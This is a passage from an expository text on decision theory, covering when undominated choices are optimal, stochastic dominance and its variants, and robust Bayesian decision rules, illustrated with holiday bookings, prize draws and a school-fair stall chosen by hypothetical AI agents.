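Taking square roots of the scores makes both friends more risk-averse. The lodge is then worth about 3.16 to Ana, the coin toss averages 1.58 for each friend, and the city hotel (C) is worth 2 to each. No mixture beats C any more, and C is the best option for w between about 0.37 and 0.63. Squaring the scores makes the friends less risk-averse. If C had originally scored 7, nothing would have dominated it, but after squaring, C scores 49 and the coin toss averages 50, so the coin toss dominates C.

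If a risk-averse person prefers a gamble to a sure outcome, a less risk-averse person who ranks the outcomes the same way does too. So a mixture that dominates an option still dominates it when everyone becomes less risk-averse. The paper also proves the harder result that no other kind of change has a guaranteed effect.

Curello and colleagues also conclude that an unobserved fallback can never explain a dominated choice. If Ana and Ben could abandon a bad holiday and visit relatives, worth 3 points to each, the lodge would be worth 10 to Ana and 3 to Ben, and the coin toss would average 6.5. The fallback makes the gamble more attractive, so it can't explain booking C.

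They also find that bringing people's interests closer together does not reliably shrink the undominated set. This is less surprising given that they require the set to shrink for every subgroup as well as for the whole population. If only Ben counts, the undominated options are his favourites, and once he cares more about Ana he may have a new favourite that was not in the original set. When both friends count, however, a dominated option stays dominated if a fixed share of each friend's score is added to the other's, because a mixture that was better for both is still better for both.

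### What neutral arguments cannot condemn

When the equivalence holds, every undominated option is best by some admissible standard. An argument that doesn't favor some admissible standards over others therefore can't show that choosing such an option was a mistake, because it would also have to hold under the standard that ranks the option best. Cheng and Börgers conclude that one can't narrow down rational choices any further than "not dominated" without relying on the disputed details. To call choosing the mountain lodge a mistake, the evaluators would have to rule out every w of 0.5 or more, which means agreeing that Ben counts for more than Ana.

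The economist Gabriel Carroll (2010), in *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences*, proves a similar result for a planner who doesn't fully know what people want, such as a school district that knows only each family's top few choices. Suppose the district is considering a lottery over ways of assigning places, and no other lottery is guaranteed to be at least as good for every family and better for at least one. Carroll shows that, under conditions similar to Cheng and Börgers', the families could have utility functions that fit what the district knows and make the lottery *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no alternative would help one family without hurting another. A critic of the lottery therefore needs more information about the families or a standard other than efficiency.

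The theorem also helps an agent that doesn't yet know the right weights. The agent can delete C and D now and still be sure its list will contain a best option once someone tells it how much Ana and Ben count.

### Where the equivalence fails

If the set of utility functions isn't convex, an option can be best for no one without being dominated. Suppose the evaluators admit only Ana's scores and Ben's scores, with no averages of the two, and the city hotel scores 6 for each friend. The city hotel is nobody's favourite, but no mixture of A and B is better for both friends, because every such mixture has a combined score of 10 and the city hotel has 12. If the averages are added back, the city hotel is the best option at w = 0.5. Adding them doesn't change which options are dominated, since a mixture that is better for both friends is better under every average of their scores. Evaluators who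 are unsure whether their set is convex should therefore test for dominance, and not infer an error because an option is never best.

Carroll's example of this failure is simpler. A planner knows that someone prefers one of two policies but not which. A fair coin toss between the policies is undominated, since shifting the odds either way might favour the wrong one. But it is never the best choice, because the person would rather have the policy they prefer for certain. The set of possible preferences isn't convex, because the average of two opposite preferences is indifference, which the planner has ruled out.

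The equivalence can also fail when the set of admissible cases is missing an edge. In an example by Cheng and Börgers, a person can take either of two bets or decline both. The admissible gains from the bets are all pairs of numbers up to 1 with a positive sum, plus the pairs in which the first bet loses exactly what the second gains. At least one bet always makes a gain, so declining is never best. Yet nothing strictly dominates declining, because an even mixture of the bets gains nothing when they cancel out, and any other mixture loses for some admissible pair. The failure is slight, since the even mixture still weakly dominates declining. Restoring the missing edge would add the case where both bets gain nothing, in which declining ties for best.

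With infinitely many options the gap can be more serious. Carroll considers utility functions of the form

u(x) = ax − bx²,

where x lies between 0 and 1 and all we know about a and b is that they are positive. Think of x as the dose of a drug whose benefit grows in proportion to the dose and whose harm grows with its square. Taking none is never best, because any dose smaller than a/b does more good than harm. But no particular dose is better than none under every admissible function, since a/b might be smaller still. A doctor who prescribes nothing is certainly missing an improvement, and no one can say what it is. (The equivalence can survive an infinity of options under stronger assumptions. Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, extends Pearce's result to games with compact sets of strategies.)

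With infinitely many possible outcomes, even a dominated option can be optimal. Under Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard argument for maximising expected utility, a person's preferences alone determine their probabilities. These probabilities need not be *countably additive*, so infinitely many events can each have probability zero but a positive probability together.

Suppose a whole number is drawn so that each number has probability zero. One act pays nothing, and another pays £1/n if the number is n. The second act is better whichever number is drawn. But the numbers up to a million have a total probability of zero, and any larger number pays less than a millionth of a pound, so the expected payment is at most a millionth of a pound. The same reasoning works for any cutoff, so the expected payment is zero. If utility is proportional to money, the two acts therefore have equal expected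 utility, and someone can maximise expected utility by choosing the act that pays nothing. This couldn't happen with finitely many possible numbers, because an average of positive amounts is positive.

Shuo Li argues in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* that all preferences satisfying Savage's axioms contain pairs like this. When there are too many possible states of the world to list, the proof also needs an extra axiom of set theory. Earlier, in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, Wakker (1993) gave an example of an agent that satisfies all the axioms but is willing to swap an act for one that is certain to turn out worse. Stinchcombe (1997) traces such paradoxes to the failure of countable additivity in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*.

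Li argues against the claim that coherent preferences protect an agent from dominated choices, and the objection succeeds against anyone who bases that claim on Savage's axioms alone. But it is easy to avoid in practice. *Savage Without Monotonicity* lists several additions that block the construction, including countable additivity and an explicit axiom against dominated choices. Wakker also notes that strict dominance still holds for acts with finitely many possible outcomes. Savage's axioms therefore don't justify paying £140 for a £90 train ticket, because fares come in whole pence and have an upper limit, so only finitely many are possible.

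## Stochastic dominance: comparing risky options without fixing a utility function

Suppose a shopping agent can enter its client in one of two free prize draws, with these chances of each prize:

| Draw | £0 | £10 | £20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The agent enters draw Y instead of draw X. Evaluators can call this a mistake without knowing how much more the client values £20 than £10, even though the agent might get lucky. X offers a 0.8 chance of at least £10, against 0.7 for Y, and a 0.5 chance of £20, against 0.3. Whatever amount the client hopes for, X is at least as likely as Y to pay that much or more.

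### First-order dominance and its proof

A *cumulative distribution function* gives, for each amount t, the probability of getting t or less. Call it F for X and G for Y. X *first-order dominates* Y if F(t) ≤ G(t) for every t and F(t) < G(t) for at least one t. Here F is 0.2 at £0 and 0.5 at £10, G is 0.3 at £0 and 0.7 at £10, and both reach 1 at £20.

The definition mentions no utility function, but it holds exactly when the two distributions differ and every non-decreasing utility function gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. To see why, build up the expected utility of X from the worst prize:

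u(0) + 0.8[u(10) − u(0)] + 0.5[u(20) − u(10)].

The formula for Y has 0.7 and 0.3 in place of 0.8 and 0.5, so X is ahead by

0.1[u(10) − u(0)] + 0.2[u(20) − u(10)].

Neither bracket can be negative if more money is never worse. If more money is always strictly better, X is strictly ahead and Y is a dominated option. For outcomes that vary continuously, Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, obtain the corresponding formula through integration by parts:

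E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫ u′(t)[G(t) − F(t)] dt.

For the other direction, suppose that F is above G at some amount t. Take the utility function that is 1 for anything more than t and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the chance of getting more than t, which is lower for X, so at least one non-decreasing function prefers Y. (If utility functions have to be smooth, a steep slope can replace the jump.)

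First-order dominance uses only the order of the outcomes. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2020) gives an example with three outcomes that are ranked but have no numerical values. One option has a 0.4 chance of the worst outcome and a 0.6 chance of the middle one. The other has a 0.7 chance of the middle outcome and a 0.3 chance of the best. The second option dominates, though nobody could calculate an expected value for either.

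### Dominance in every state and dominance between distributions

One option can stochastically dominate another and still turn out worse half the time. In another of Tarsney's examples, a Heads ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and a Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. The Tails ticket stochastically dominates because both tickets have an even chance of winning and its prize is larger. It doesn't dominate state by state, because the Heads ticket is better when the coin lands heads.

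Moving from states to distributions requires assuming that only the possible outcomes and their probabilities matter, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls "stochasticism". Under that assumption, the Tails ticket is exactly as good as a ticket paying $2 on heads, and that ticket is at least as good as the Heads ticket however the coin lands.

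The assumption fails if the description of the outcomes leaves out something important. An umbrella is worth more on a wet day than on a dry one, so getting an umbrella if it rains and getting one if it doesn't are different outcomes, even when rain and no rain are equally likely.

A more serious dispute concerns outcomes that the client can't rank. Suppose the client can't rank a mountain weekend against a beach weekend, and adding £5 to either one doesn't change that. One voucher gives the mountain weekend if a coin lands heads and the beach weekend if it lands tails. Another gives the beach weekend plus £5 on heads and the mountain weekend plus £5 on tails. However the coin lands, the client can't rank the two results, so some philosophers conclude that either voucher is a reasonable choice.

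Tarsney disagrees, because the verdict depends on which results one assigns to the same state. Evaluators who represent the client's uncertainty with a set of utility functions must agree with Tarsney. Each function in the set ranks either weekend higher with the £5 than without it, so each gives the second voucher a higher expected utility.

### Second-order dominance

Now suppose the client can have £10 for certain or an even chance of £0 or £20. Neither option first-order dominates the other, because the first is more likely to pay at least £10, but only the second can pay £20. Evaluators can rank them if they consider only risk-averse utility functions. In expected utility theory, these are the *concave* functions, for which each extra pound adds no more utility than the pound before it.

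X *second-order dominates* Y if, for every amount x,

∫ [G(t) − F(t)] dt ≥ 0, integrating over all t up to x,

with a strict inequality for at least one x. F may now rise above G in places, as long as X has already built up a large enough lead at lower amounts. A lead at higher amounts can't compensate for a shortfall lower down, because a risk-averse person may care very little about the higher amounts.

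For the certain £10, F is 0 below £10 and 1 from £10 up, while the gamble's G is 0.5 from £0 up to £20. The integral of G − F rises to 5 at £10 and falls back to 0 at £20 without going negative, so the certain £10 dominates. For a certain £9, the integral rises to 4.5 and then falls to −1, so the £9 doesn't dominate. (The integral always ends at the difference between the two averages.) The gamble doesn't dominate the £9 either, because only the gamble risks paying nothing. Someone who values every pound equally prefers the gamble, which averages £10, while someone whose utility is the square root of the amount prefers the £9, which has a utility of 3 compared with an average of about 2.24 for the gamble.

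The proof is like the one for first-order dominance, but it replaces the functions that jump from 0 to 1 with functions that count money up to a cap c and ignore the rest. If no prize is negative, the expected value of such a function is c minus the area under the cumulative distribution up to c. The condition on the integral therefore means that X does at least as well as Y under every cap. Over a bounded range, any non-decreasing concave function is a constant plus a weighted sum of capped functions, or a limit of such sums, so its expected value is also at least as high for X as for Y.

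### Verdicts that don't depend on expected utility theory

Some decision theorists reject expected utility because it leaves no room for a person who gives extra weight to the worse possibilities. Rank-dependent utility theory, from the economist John Quiggin, and risk-weighted utility theory, from the philosopher Lara Buchak, both allow this. They put each chance of doing at least so well through an increasing function r, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Draw X is then worth

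u(0) + r(0.8)[u(10) − u(0)] + r(0.5)[u(20) − u(10)],

and the formula for Y has r(0.7) and r(0.3). With r(p) = p² and utility equal to the amount in pounds, X is worth 8.9 and Y is worth 5.8. Any other increasing r also leaves X ahead, because r(0.8) is greater than r(0.7) and r(0.5) is greater than r(0.3).

Tarsney points out that the most widely discussed alternatives to expected utility theory all respect first-order dominance. The original version of prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, violated it, and Tarsney writes that this is largely why a later version replaced it.

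Second-order dominance is less secure. With r(p) = √p and a utility function that has no bias towards risk, the even chance of £0 or £20 is worth about 14.1, more than the certain £10. Evaluators who rely on second-order dominance therefore have to rule out such an r as well as utility functions that favour risk.

### A slightly worse worst case

Leshno and Levy ask the reader to choose between a certain $1 and a gamble with a 99% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They expect everyone to take the gamble, but it doesn't dominate the dollar by either test, because it might pay nothing. A utility function capped at $1 gives the dollar a score of 1 and the gamble a score of 0.99, even if the prize is a billion dollars.

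This severely limits comparisons of AI systems. A new version that does better in nearly every case will often have some rare failure that the old one didn't, and if that failure is worse than anything the old version did, the new version can't dominate the old one.

Leshno and Levy's remedy, *almost stochastic dominance*, excludes the extreme utility functions. They measure the area between the two cumulative distributions where F is above G, and divide it by the total area between them. If the result is at most a chosen ε below 1/2, X almost dominates Y. They proved that this happens exactly when X is at least as good as Y under every utility function whose steepest slope is at most 1/ε − 1 times its shallowest.

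For the gamble against the dollar, F is above G only between $0 and $1, by 0.01, so the area where F is above G is 0.01. The total area between the curves is about 990,000, so the ratio of the first area to the second is about one in 99 million. Evaluators can therefore prefer the gamble as long as they agree that no dollar between the first and the millionth is worth more than about 99 million times any other. This is a bound on trade-off weights, like the limits on the value of an hour, but it compares dollars with other dollars.

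When ε is just below 1/2, only utility functions that are almost straight lines remain, and the test reduces to comparing average payouts. As ε approaches 0, the test becomes ordinary first-order dominance. Leshno and Levy suggest choosing ε by offering people two gambles, raising the top prize of one until, say, 95% of them choose it, and calculating ε at that point. This experiment would show which preferences are rare, but a rare preference isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, the client who needs £100 to get home has a good reason for an extreme utility function that evening.

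Financial advisers often recommend holding more shares over longer periods. In their main application, Leshno and Levy argue that shares come to almost dominate bonds as the period lengthens. But investors with constant relative risk aversion judge gambles by the proportion of their wealth at stake. If such an investor prefers bonds to shares over one year, and returns are independent from year to year, they will prefer bonds over any number of years. Leshno and Levy classify these preferences as extreme, though economists routinely assume them, and concede that the classification is "rather subjective".

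Their second-order version also contained an error. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) gives a counterexample with two gambles. The first pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 otherwise, and the second pays 3 with probability 3/4 and 1 otherwise. The first almost dominates the second under the original definition with ε = 1/5, but the second has higher expected utility under one of the permitted utility functions. The paper repairs the definition by comparing running totals of the areas under the curves, and the repaired test requires ε to be at least 3/8 for this pair. The first-order theorem was unaffected.

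### Adding background uncertainty

The client's total wealth depends on their job, their house and much else as well as the gamble. If the client cares about the total, the evaluators should compare X + Z with Y + Z, where Z is the uncertain wealth from these other sources.

*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) proves that whenever X has a higher average than Y, some Z independent of both makes X + Z first-order dominate Y + Z. It also proves that when the averages are equal and X has the lower variance, some such Z makes X + Z second-order dominate Y + Z. Adding the same independent background uncertainty to both options never removes existing dominance.

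Adding Z smooths the two cumulative distributions by replacing each point on a curve with an average of the points around it. If X has the higher average, G exceeds F on balance, so enough smoothing can raise G above F everywhere. The amount of smoothing needed can be modest. For a gamble that wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, Pomatto and colleagues construct a background with a standard deviation of $3,525 that makes accepting the gamble dominate declining it.

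No normal distribution, however wide, would work as the background for this gamble. The problem is in the tails, where totals are very high or very low. Far enough into the left tail, a normal density rises so quickly from one dollar to the next that the risk of losing $10 outweighs the chance of winning $12. Pomatto and colleagues use a background that is almost normal but includes a small amount of heavier-tailed noise.

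Tarsney, who found the effect independently, asks for a background whose density changes by at most some fixed percentage per unit. In practice this means tails that shrink no faster than exponentially. The background must also be independent of the choice and add to the option's own payoff, and it must be wide compared with what is at stake. Tarsney's basic example is an action that has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, compared with doing nothing. The action dominates if, for every total x,

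P(x − 2 ≤ Z < x) > P(x ≤ Z < x + 1).

On the left are the background totals that two extra lives would lift to x or above, and on the right are those that one death would drag below x. Suppose that Z has a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|z|/s), so that a larger s means a wider spread. The condition is hardest to meet in the left tail, where it becomes

e^(1/s) + e^(−2/s) < 2.

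This holds when s is above about 2.08. At that value, half of the probability lies within about 1.44 lives of the centre, so very little background uncertainty is enough.

Background uncertainty and almost dominance are closely related. If utility depends on the total of the gamble and the background, averaging over the background gives a utility function for the gamble alone. If the background's density changes by at most a factor of R across the range of possible payoffs, the averaged function's steepest slope is at most R times its shallowest, however extreme the original function was. Leshno and Levy's theorem then applies with 1/ε − 1 = R. Leshno and Levy exclude extreme utility functions by convention, whereas with enough background uncertainty those functions are no longer extreme after averaging.

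Background uncertainty has much less effect when an option's appeal comes from a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Tarsney considers an action with a one-half chance of causing one death, against a Laplace-distributed background that is 95% likely to lie within 500 lives of its centre. If the action could also save two lives, its expected value is positive when the probability of saving them is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing when that probability is above about 0.2523. If it could save 2,000 lives, the expected-value threshold is 0.00025 and the dominance threshold is about 0.0030, twelve times higher. Increasing the number of lives further barely lowers the dominance threshold.

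How much this helps depends on what the person cares about. Tarsney considers people who care about the total value in the universe, and argues that their uncertainty about it is enormous and heavy-tailed. Thin tails would require them to become ever more confident that one extreme total is likelier than another almost identical one. Giving any credence to a heavy-tailed distribution also makes their overall distribution heavy-tailed.

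This is harder to apply to the shopping agent's client, whose wealth has upper and lower limits and may depend on the same events as the gamble. A background with limits can't make an option dominate if the option's worst outcome is worse than the alternative's, although the remaining violation may be small enough for almost dominance. And if the evaluators assess each purchase by its own cost and benefits, ignoring the client's total wealth, there is no background to add.

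### Objections to using dominance alone

Hardly anyone objects to the rule that one should never choose a stochastically dominated option. One objection involves the St Petersburg gamble, in which the player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if the first toss lands heads and doubles with each extra toss, so the expected value is infinite. Some philosophers consider it absurd that a third gamble can dominate each of two linked St Petersburg gambles and yet be dominated by their average. Tarsney replies that averaging can be an improvement when expected values are infinite.

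Tarsney also defends a much bolder rule, under which an option is permissible if no other option dominates it. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it "absurd" to claim that dominance can replace expected value, but accepts dominance as a backup when expected values fail. For example, adding 1 to every prize of a St Petersburg gamble leaves its expected value infinite, but the new gamble dominates the original.

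Without background uncertainty, the bold rule permits someone to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Standard expected utility theory also permits this, because utility may be any increasing function of value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Tarsney relies on background uncertainty to rule out such choices. Whether someone must take a risk to save lives nearby can then depend on how uncertain they are about beings in distant galaxies whom they will never affect.

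Tarsney defends this odd result with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, who can choose 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose a magic box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of happy years, drawn from a Laplace distribution with s = 10,000. The gamble now gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching any total he might care about, including 100 years. That is a persuasive reason to take it, whether the uncertainty comes from a box or from a distant galaxy. But the argument then depends on the claim about tails, which no observation is likely to settle.

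Others object that the rule still demands too much. In the comments on *Layman's summary of resolving Pascallian decision problems*, one reader had expected an argument against accepting wagers on tiny probabilities of huge payoffs. But when background uncertainty is wide enough, Tarsney's rule can require a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Tarsney accepts this, arguing that the case for dominance is stronger than intuitions about such gambles. Putting an upper limit on utility doesn't remove the requirement, because a dominant option is better under every increasing utility function, including bounded ones.

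The bold rule also doesn't require choices to be consistent with each other. The Monday and Tuesday train bookings could each pass it, since neither was dominated when the agent made it. Evaluators looking for errors can avoid most of these disputes because they need only the accepted rule against choosing dominated options. However, they have to leave open whether an undominated choice was good.

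### Outcomes with several dimensions

When an outcome has several dimensions, X first-order dominates Y if their distributions differ and X has at least as high an expected utility under every function that never falls when one dimension improves and the others stay the same. Comparing the dimensions one at a time isn't enough. Suppose an agent books separate holidays for Ana and Ben, and each holiday turns out either good or bad:

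| Result | Booking X | Booking Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | 0.55 | 0 |
| Only Ana's good | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only Ben's good | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both bad | 0.45 | 0 |

Each friend has a 0.55 chance of a good holiday with X and a 0.5 chance with Y, so X is better for both. But someone who cares above all that at least one of them has a good holiday prefers Y, which guarantees it. X therefore doesn't dominate Y if we allow every evaluation function that rises as either friend's holiday improves.

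The full test uses *upper sets*. If an outcome is in an upper set, so is every outcome that is at least as good on every dimension. X dominates Y if X is at least as likely as Y to land in each upper set, and strictly more likely for at least one. "At least one good holiday" is an upper set, and X is less likely than Y to land in it, so X does not dominate Y. The proof is the same as in one dimension, with upper sets in place of "more than t".

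The number of comparisons grows very quickly with the number of good-or-bad dimensions. There are four upper sets to check with two dimensions, 18 with three, and 7,579 with five, excluding the empty set and the set of all outcomes.

Evaluators can avoid most of this work by considering only utility functions that add up a separate score for each dimension. They can then compare the dimensions one at a time, and X beats Y. But this restriction assumes that the value of Ana's good holiday doesn't depend on whether Ben has one too, which is a value judgement. It excludes anyone who would choose Y to make sure somebody enjoys themselves, and anyone who would accept slightly worse odds for each friend to avoid one having a good time while the other is miserable.

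## Robust Bayes: verdicts that hold for every reasonable probability

Stochastic dominance takes the probabilities as given and lets the utility function vary. But people often disagree about the probabilities. Suppose an AI agent has to choose the one product that a stall at a school fair will sell. The profit depends on whether it rains, and the agent's evidence supports any probability of rain p from 0.3 to 0.6.

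| Act | Profit if it rains | Profit if it is dry | Expected profit | Range over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: umbrellas | £12 | £0 | 12p | £3.60 to £7.20 |
| b: ice cream | £2 | £8 | 8 − 6p | £4.40 to £6.20 |
| c: bread | £5 | £5 | 5 | £5 |
| d: newspapers | £3 | £3 | 3 | £3 |

Let utility equal profit for now. Selling newspapers is a mistake because bread earns £2 more in any weather. Selling umbrellas isn't clearly a mistake, since they have the highest expected profit if p is above 4/9. It's harder to tell whether selling bread is a mistake.

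### Replacing one prior with a set

A *prior* is the probability assignment someone has before seeing new data. A Bayesian updates the prior as data arrive and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Rios Insua and Ruggeri's *Robust Bayesian Analysis* lists the prior, the loss (utility with the sign reversed) and the statistical model as inputs. It aims to answer the old complaint that Bayesian conclusions depend on subjective choices.

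The analyst replaces the single prior with a set of priors, computes the range of expected utilities, and keeps only the conclusions that hold for every prior in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one probability function.

One common way to build the set is *ε-contamination*. The analyst starts with a base prior, gives it weight 1 − ε, and gives the remaining ε to any alternative from some class. If the base forecast puts the chance of rain at 3/7 and ε is 0.3, the contaminated probability is 0.3 + 0.3q, where q is the alternative's chance of rain. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the contaminated probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.6.

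Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, distinguishes a set of reasonable priors, each of which somebody could sensibly hold, from a reasonable set, in which only the upper and lower limits need to be sensible and individual priors may be odd. If every prior in the set is reasonable, an agent can defend an act by pointing to one that makes it best. That defence may fail for a reasonable set, because the prior may be one that nobody would hold.

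The set of probabilities should also reflect what the agent could have known when it decided. Evaluators who learn afterwards that it rained can't use that to fault the choice of ice cream.

### Four rules for choosing with a set of priors

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for such problems, crediting maximality to Peter Walley and E-admissibility to Isaac Levi and I. J. Good. Four of them give these results for the stall:

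| Rule | An act survives if | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | no other act's lowest expected utility is above this act's highest | a, b, c |
| Maximality | no single act has higher expected utility under every prior | a, b, c |
| E-admissibility | it has the highest expected utility under at least one prior | a, b |
| Γ-maximin | its lowest expected utility is at least as high as any other act's | c |

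Every E-admissible act is maximal, because an act that is best under some prior can't be worse than any single alternative under every prior. No maximal act is interval-dominated, because an act whose lowest expected utility is above another's highest is better under every prior. Γ-maximin choices are maximal too, because an alternative that did better under every prior would also have a higher lowest expected utility.

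Interval dominance and maximality give the same verdicts on the four products, but their verdicts differ if a second supplier offers the same umbrellas for £1 more. The expensive umbrellas have an expected profit of £2.60 to £6.20. Maximality rules them out because the cheap umbrellas earn £1 more under every prior. Interval dominance doesn't rule them out, because £6.20 is above bread's £5. It compares the cheap umbrellas at p = 0.3 with the expensive ones at p = 0.6, even though p can't have both values at once.

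People sometimes reason this way. *An Axiomatic Approach to Failures in Contingent Reasoning* (Miyashita and Nakamura, 2021) derives a rule very close to interval dominance from axioms for someone who can't compare two acts case by case. Under the rule's extreme version, which allows every possible belief, no bid in a second-price auction counts as a mistake, even though bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. A choice that fails interval dominance is especially hard to excuse, because even someone who can't reason case by case could see the mistake.

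Interval dominance is also quick to check. For n acts, Troffaes counts 2n optimisation problems, compared with n² − n for maximality. With 100 acts, that is 200 problems instead of 9,900, so evaluators can use interval dominance as a first filter, and it won't remove any act that the other rules would keep.

### Is selling bread a mistake?

Whatever p is, either umbrellas or ice cream has an expected profit of at least £5.33, so bread is never best. By the equivalence between never being best and being dominated, some mixture must beat it. Choosing umbrellas with probability 1/3 and ice cream with probability 2/3 gives

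(1/3)(12p) + (2/3)(8 − 6p) = 16/3,

or about £5.33 whatever p is. Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when mixtures are available and the set of priors is convex and closed, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, explain. They also give an example in which the set of priors lacks part of its edge and the two rules disagree even with mixtures.

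As with Ana and Ben's holiday, the agent can divide the stall instead of randomising. If profits are proportional to the amount stocked, a stall with one-third umbrellas and two-thirds ice cream earns £5.33 in either weather, so even interval dominance rejects bread. Bread is therefore controversial only if the agent can neither divide the stall nor randomise.

In that case the answer depends partly on why there is a set of priors. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes people who have a definite probability that nobody has measured exactly from people who have no definite probability. If the agent has a definite p between 0.3 and 0.6, it chose badly by its own standards, because another product was better at that p. If it has no definite p, this argument fails, but Levi would still reject bread because he requires a choice to be best under some permitted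 probability.

Γ-maximin selects bread because bread has the highest minimum expected profit. But its verdicts can reverse when the evaluators rule out some probabilities. If they learn that p is at least 0.5, the lowest expected profit from umbrellas becomes £6, and Γ-maximin requires the agent to sell umbrellas, which the rule previously rejected. An evaluator who treated every departure from Γ-maximin as an error would then have to withdraw some of those verdicts. This can't happen under the other three rules, because an act that fails with the wider set of priors also fails with the narrower one.

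Schervish and colleagues show that under Γ-maximin, maximality or E-admissibility, no finite collection of bets that the rule favours over not betting can add up to a certain loss. So a common argument against unusual decision rules, that they lead people into combinations of bets that are certain to lose money, doesn't apply to these three rules.

### Convincing others, and not being convinced

The economist Truman Bewley proposed ranking one act above another only when every prior agrees. In the version used by Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, act f is at least as good as act g exactly when

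E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in the set.

A ranking provably takes this form if it meets a few conditions. The main ones are that it is transitive, respects dominance in every state, orders all certain outcomes, and satisfies *independence*, which means that mixing two acts with the same third act in the same proportions never changes their order. The ranking then determines the set of priors uniquely.

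Gilboa and colleagues call a choice *objectively rational* if the chooser can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others can't convince the chooser that it is wrong. They model objective rationality with Bewley's unanimity rule and subjective rationality with Γ-maximin. A condition they call Caution connects the two by requiring the chooser to rank a certain act at least as high as an uncertain one unless the chooser can prove that the uncertain one is at least as good. At the stall, nobody can prove that umbrellas or ice cream is at least as good as bread, so a cautious agent sells bread.

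To show that an agent made an error, a critic has to prove its choice wrong. The simplest way is to name an alternative that is better under every prior. By this standard, selling newspapers is an error, but selling umbrellas, ice cream or bread is not. If the agent instead had to prove its choice right, it would be in error whatever it sold, because none of those three products is better than the other two under every prior.

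A critic could instead show that the agent's preferences contradict each other, as the Monday and Tuesday train bookings did. Gilboa and colleagues think that someone with circular preferences can be convinced that something is wrong. There is a similar argument against choosing bread. If the agent prefers bread to both umbrellas and ice cream, independence implies that it prefers bread to any mixture of the two. But the one-third mixture has a higher expected profit than bread in either weather.

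This argument works only if the agent accepts independence, and Gilboa and colleagues deny that a rational agent must. They imagine someone who knows nothing about two states and is indifferent between a bet that pays 1 in the first and a bet that pays 1 in the second. Combining half of each bet guarantees 1/2, so that person may sensibly prefer the combination to either bet alone, which violates independence. They consider it an empirical question whether people find such a violation embarrassing. Evaluators therefore have much firmer grounds for finding an error in the newspaper example than in the bread example.

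Gilboa and colleagues call Caution a demanding assumption and acknowledge that many people find worst-case evaluation unreasonable. Without Caution, the agent could make its final choice using a smaller set of priors than it uses for its proofs, or even a single prior, and sell umbrellas or ice cream.

### When beliefs and values both vary

Bread is never best if utility equals profit, but it can be best if the agent is risk-averse, as the city hotel was in the holiday example. If utility is the square root of profit, bread is the best product at p = 0.5. Evaluators who consider both that utility function and that probability reasonable can still reject bread if the agent could have stocked the stall with one-third umbrellas and two-thirds ice cream. That mix guarantees £5.33, while bread guarantees only £5, so the mix is better for anyone who wants more money.

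Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, notes that a set of probabilities is typically convex when the utility function is fixed, as is a set of utility functions when the probabilities are fixed. But a set of probability–utility pairs is usually not convex, even if the evaluators chose the probabilities and the utility functions from separate convex sets. So here too, an act can be undominated without being best for any pair.

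Ana and Ben's holiday can illustrate this with new scores. Suppose the week will be cold with probability p and mild otherwise. At the mountain lodge both friends score 10 in a cold week, but in a mild week Ana scores 10 and Ben 0. At the beach hotel both score 10 in a mild week, but in a cold week Ben scores 10 and Ana 0. Both score 7 at the city hotel in any weather. If Ana's score has weight w, the expected weighted scores are

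lodge: 10[1 − (1 − p)(1 − w)],
beach: 10[1 − pw],
city: 7.

The evaluators allow any p and any w from 0.2 to 0.8, in any combination. The city hotel is never best, because either the lodge or the beach always scores at least 7.5. This follows because the product of (1 − p)(1 − w) and pw is at most 1/16, so at least one of the two is at most 1/4.

Yet no coin toss between the lodge and the beach, however weighted, beats the city hotel for every pair. When p and w are both 0.2, the lodge scores 3.6 and the beach 9.6. When both are 0.8, the lodge scores 9.6 and the beach 3.6. Any coin toss has scores that add up to 13.2 across these two cases, so it scores 6.6 or less in at least one of them, which is lower than the city hotel's score.

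The reason is that expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, and an average of products is generally not the product of the averages. Averaging the scores from the two cases gives 6.6 for both the lodge and the beach, which would make the city hotel best. But averaging p and w gives 0.5 for each, so the lodge and the beach each score 7.5. To reproduce the averaged scores with a cold week as likely as a mild one, Ana's weight would have to be 0.68 in a cold week and 0.32 in a mild one, and few people would say that she matters more when it is cold. Nau calls utilities that vary like this *state-dependent* and shows that allowing them restores convexity.

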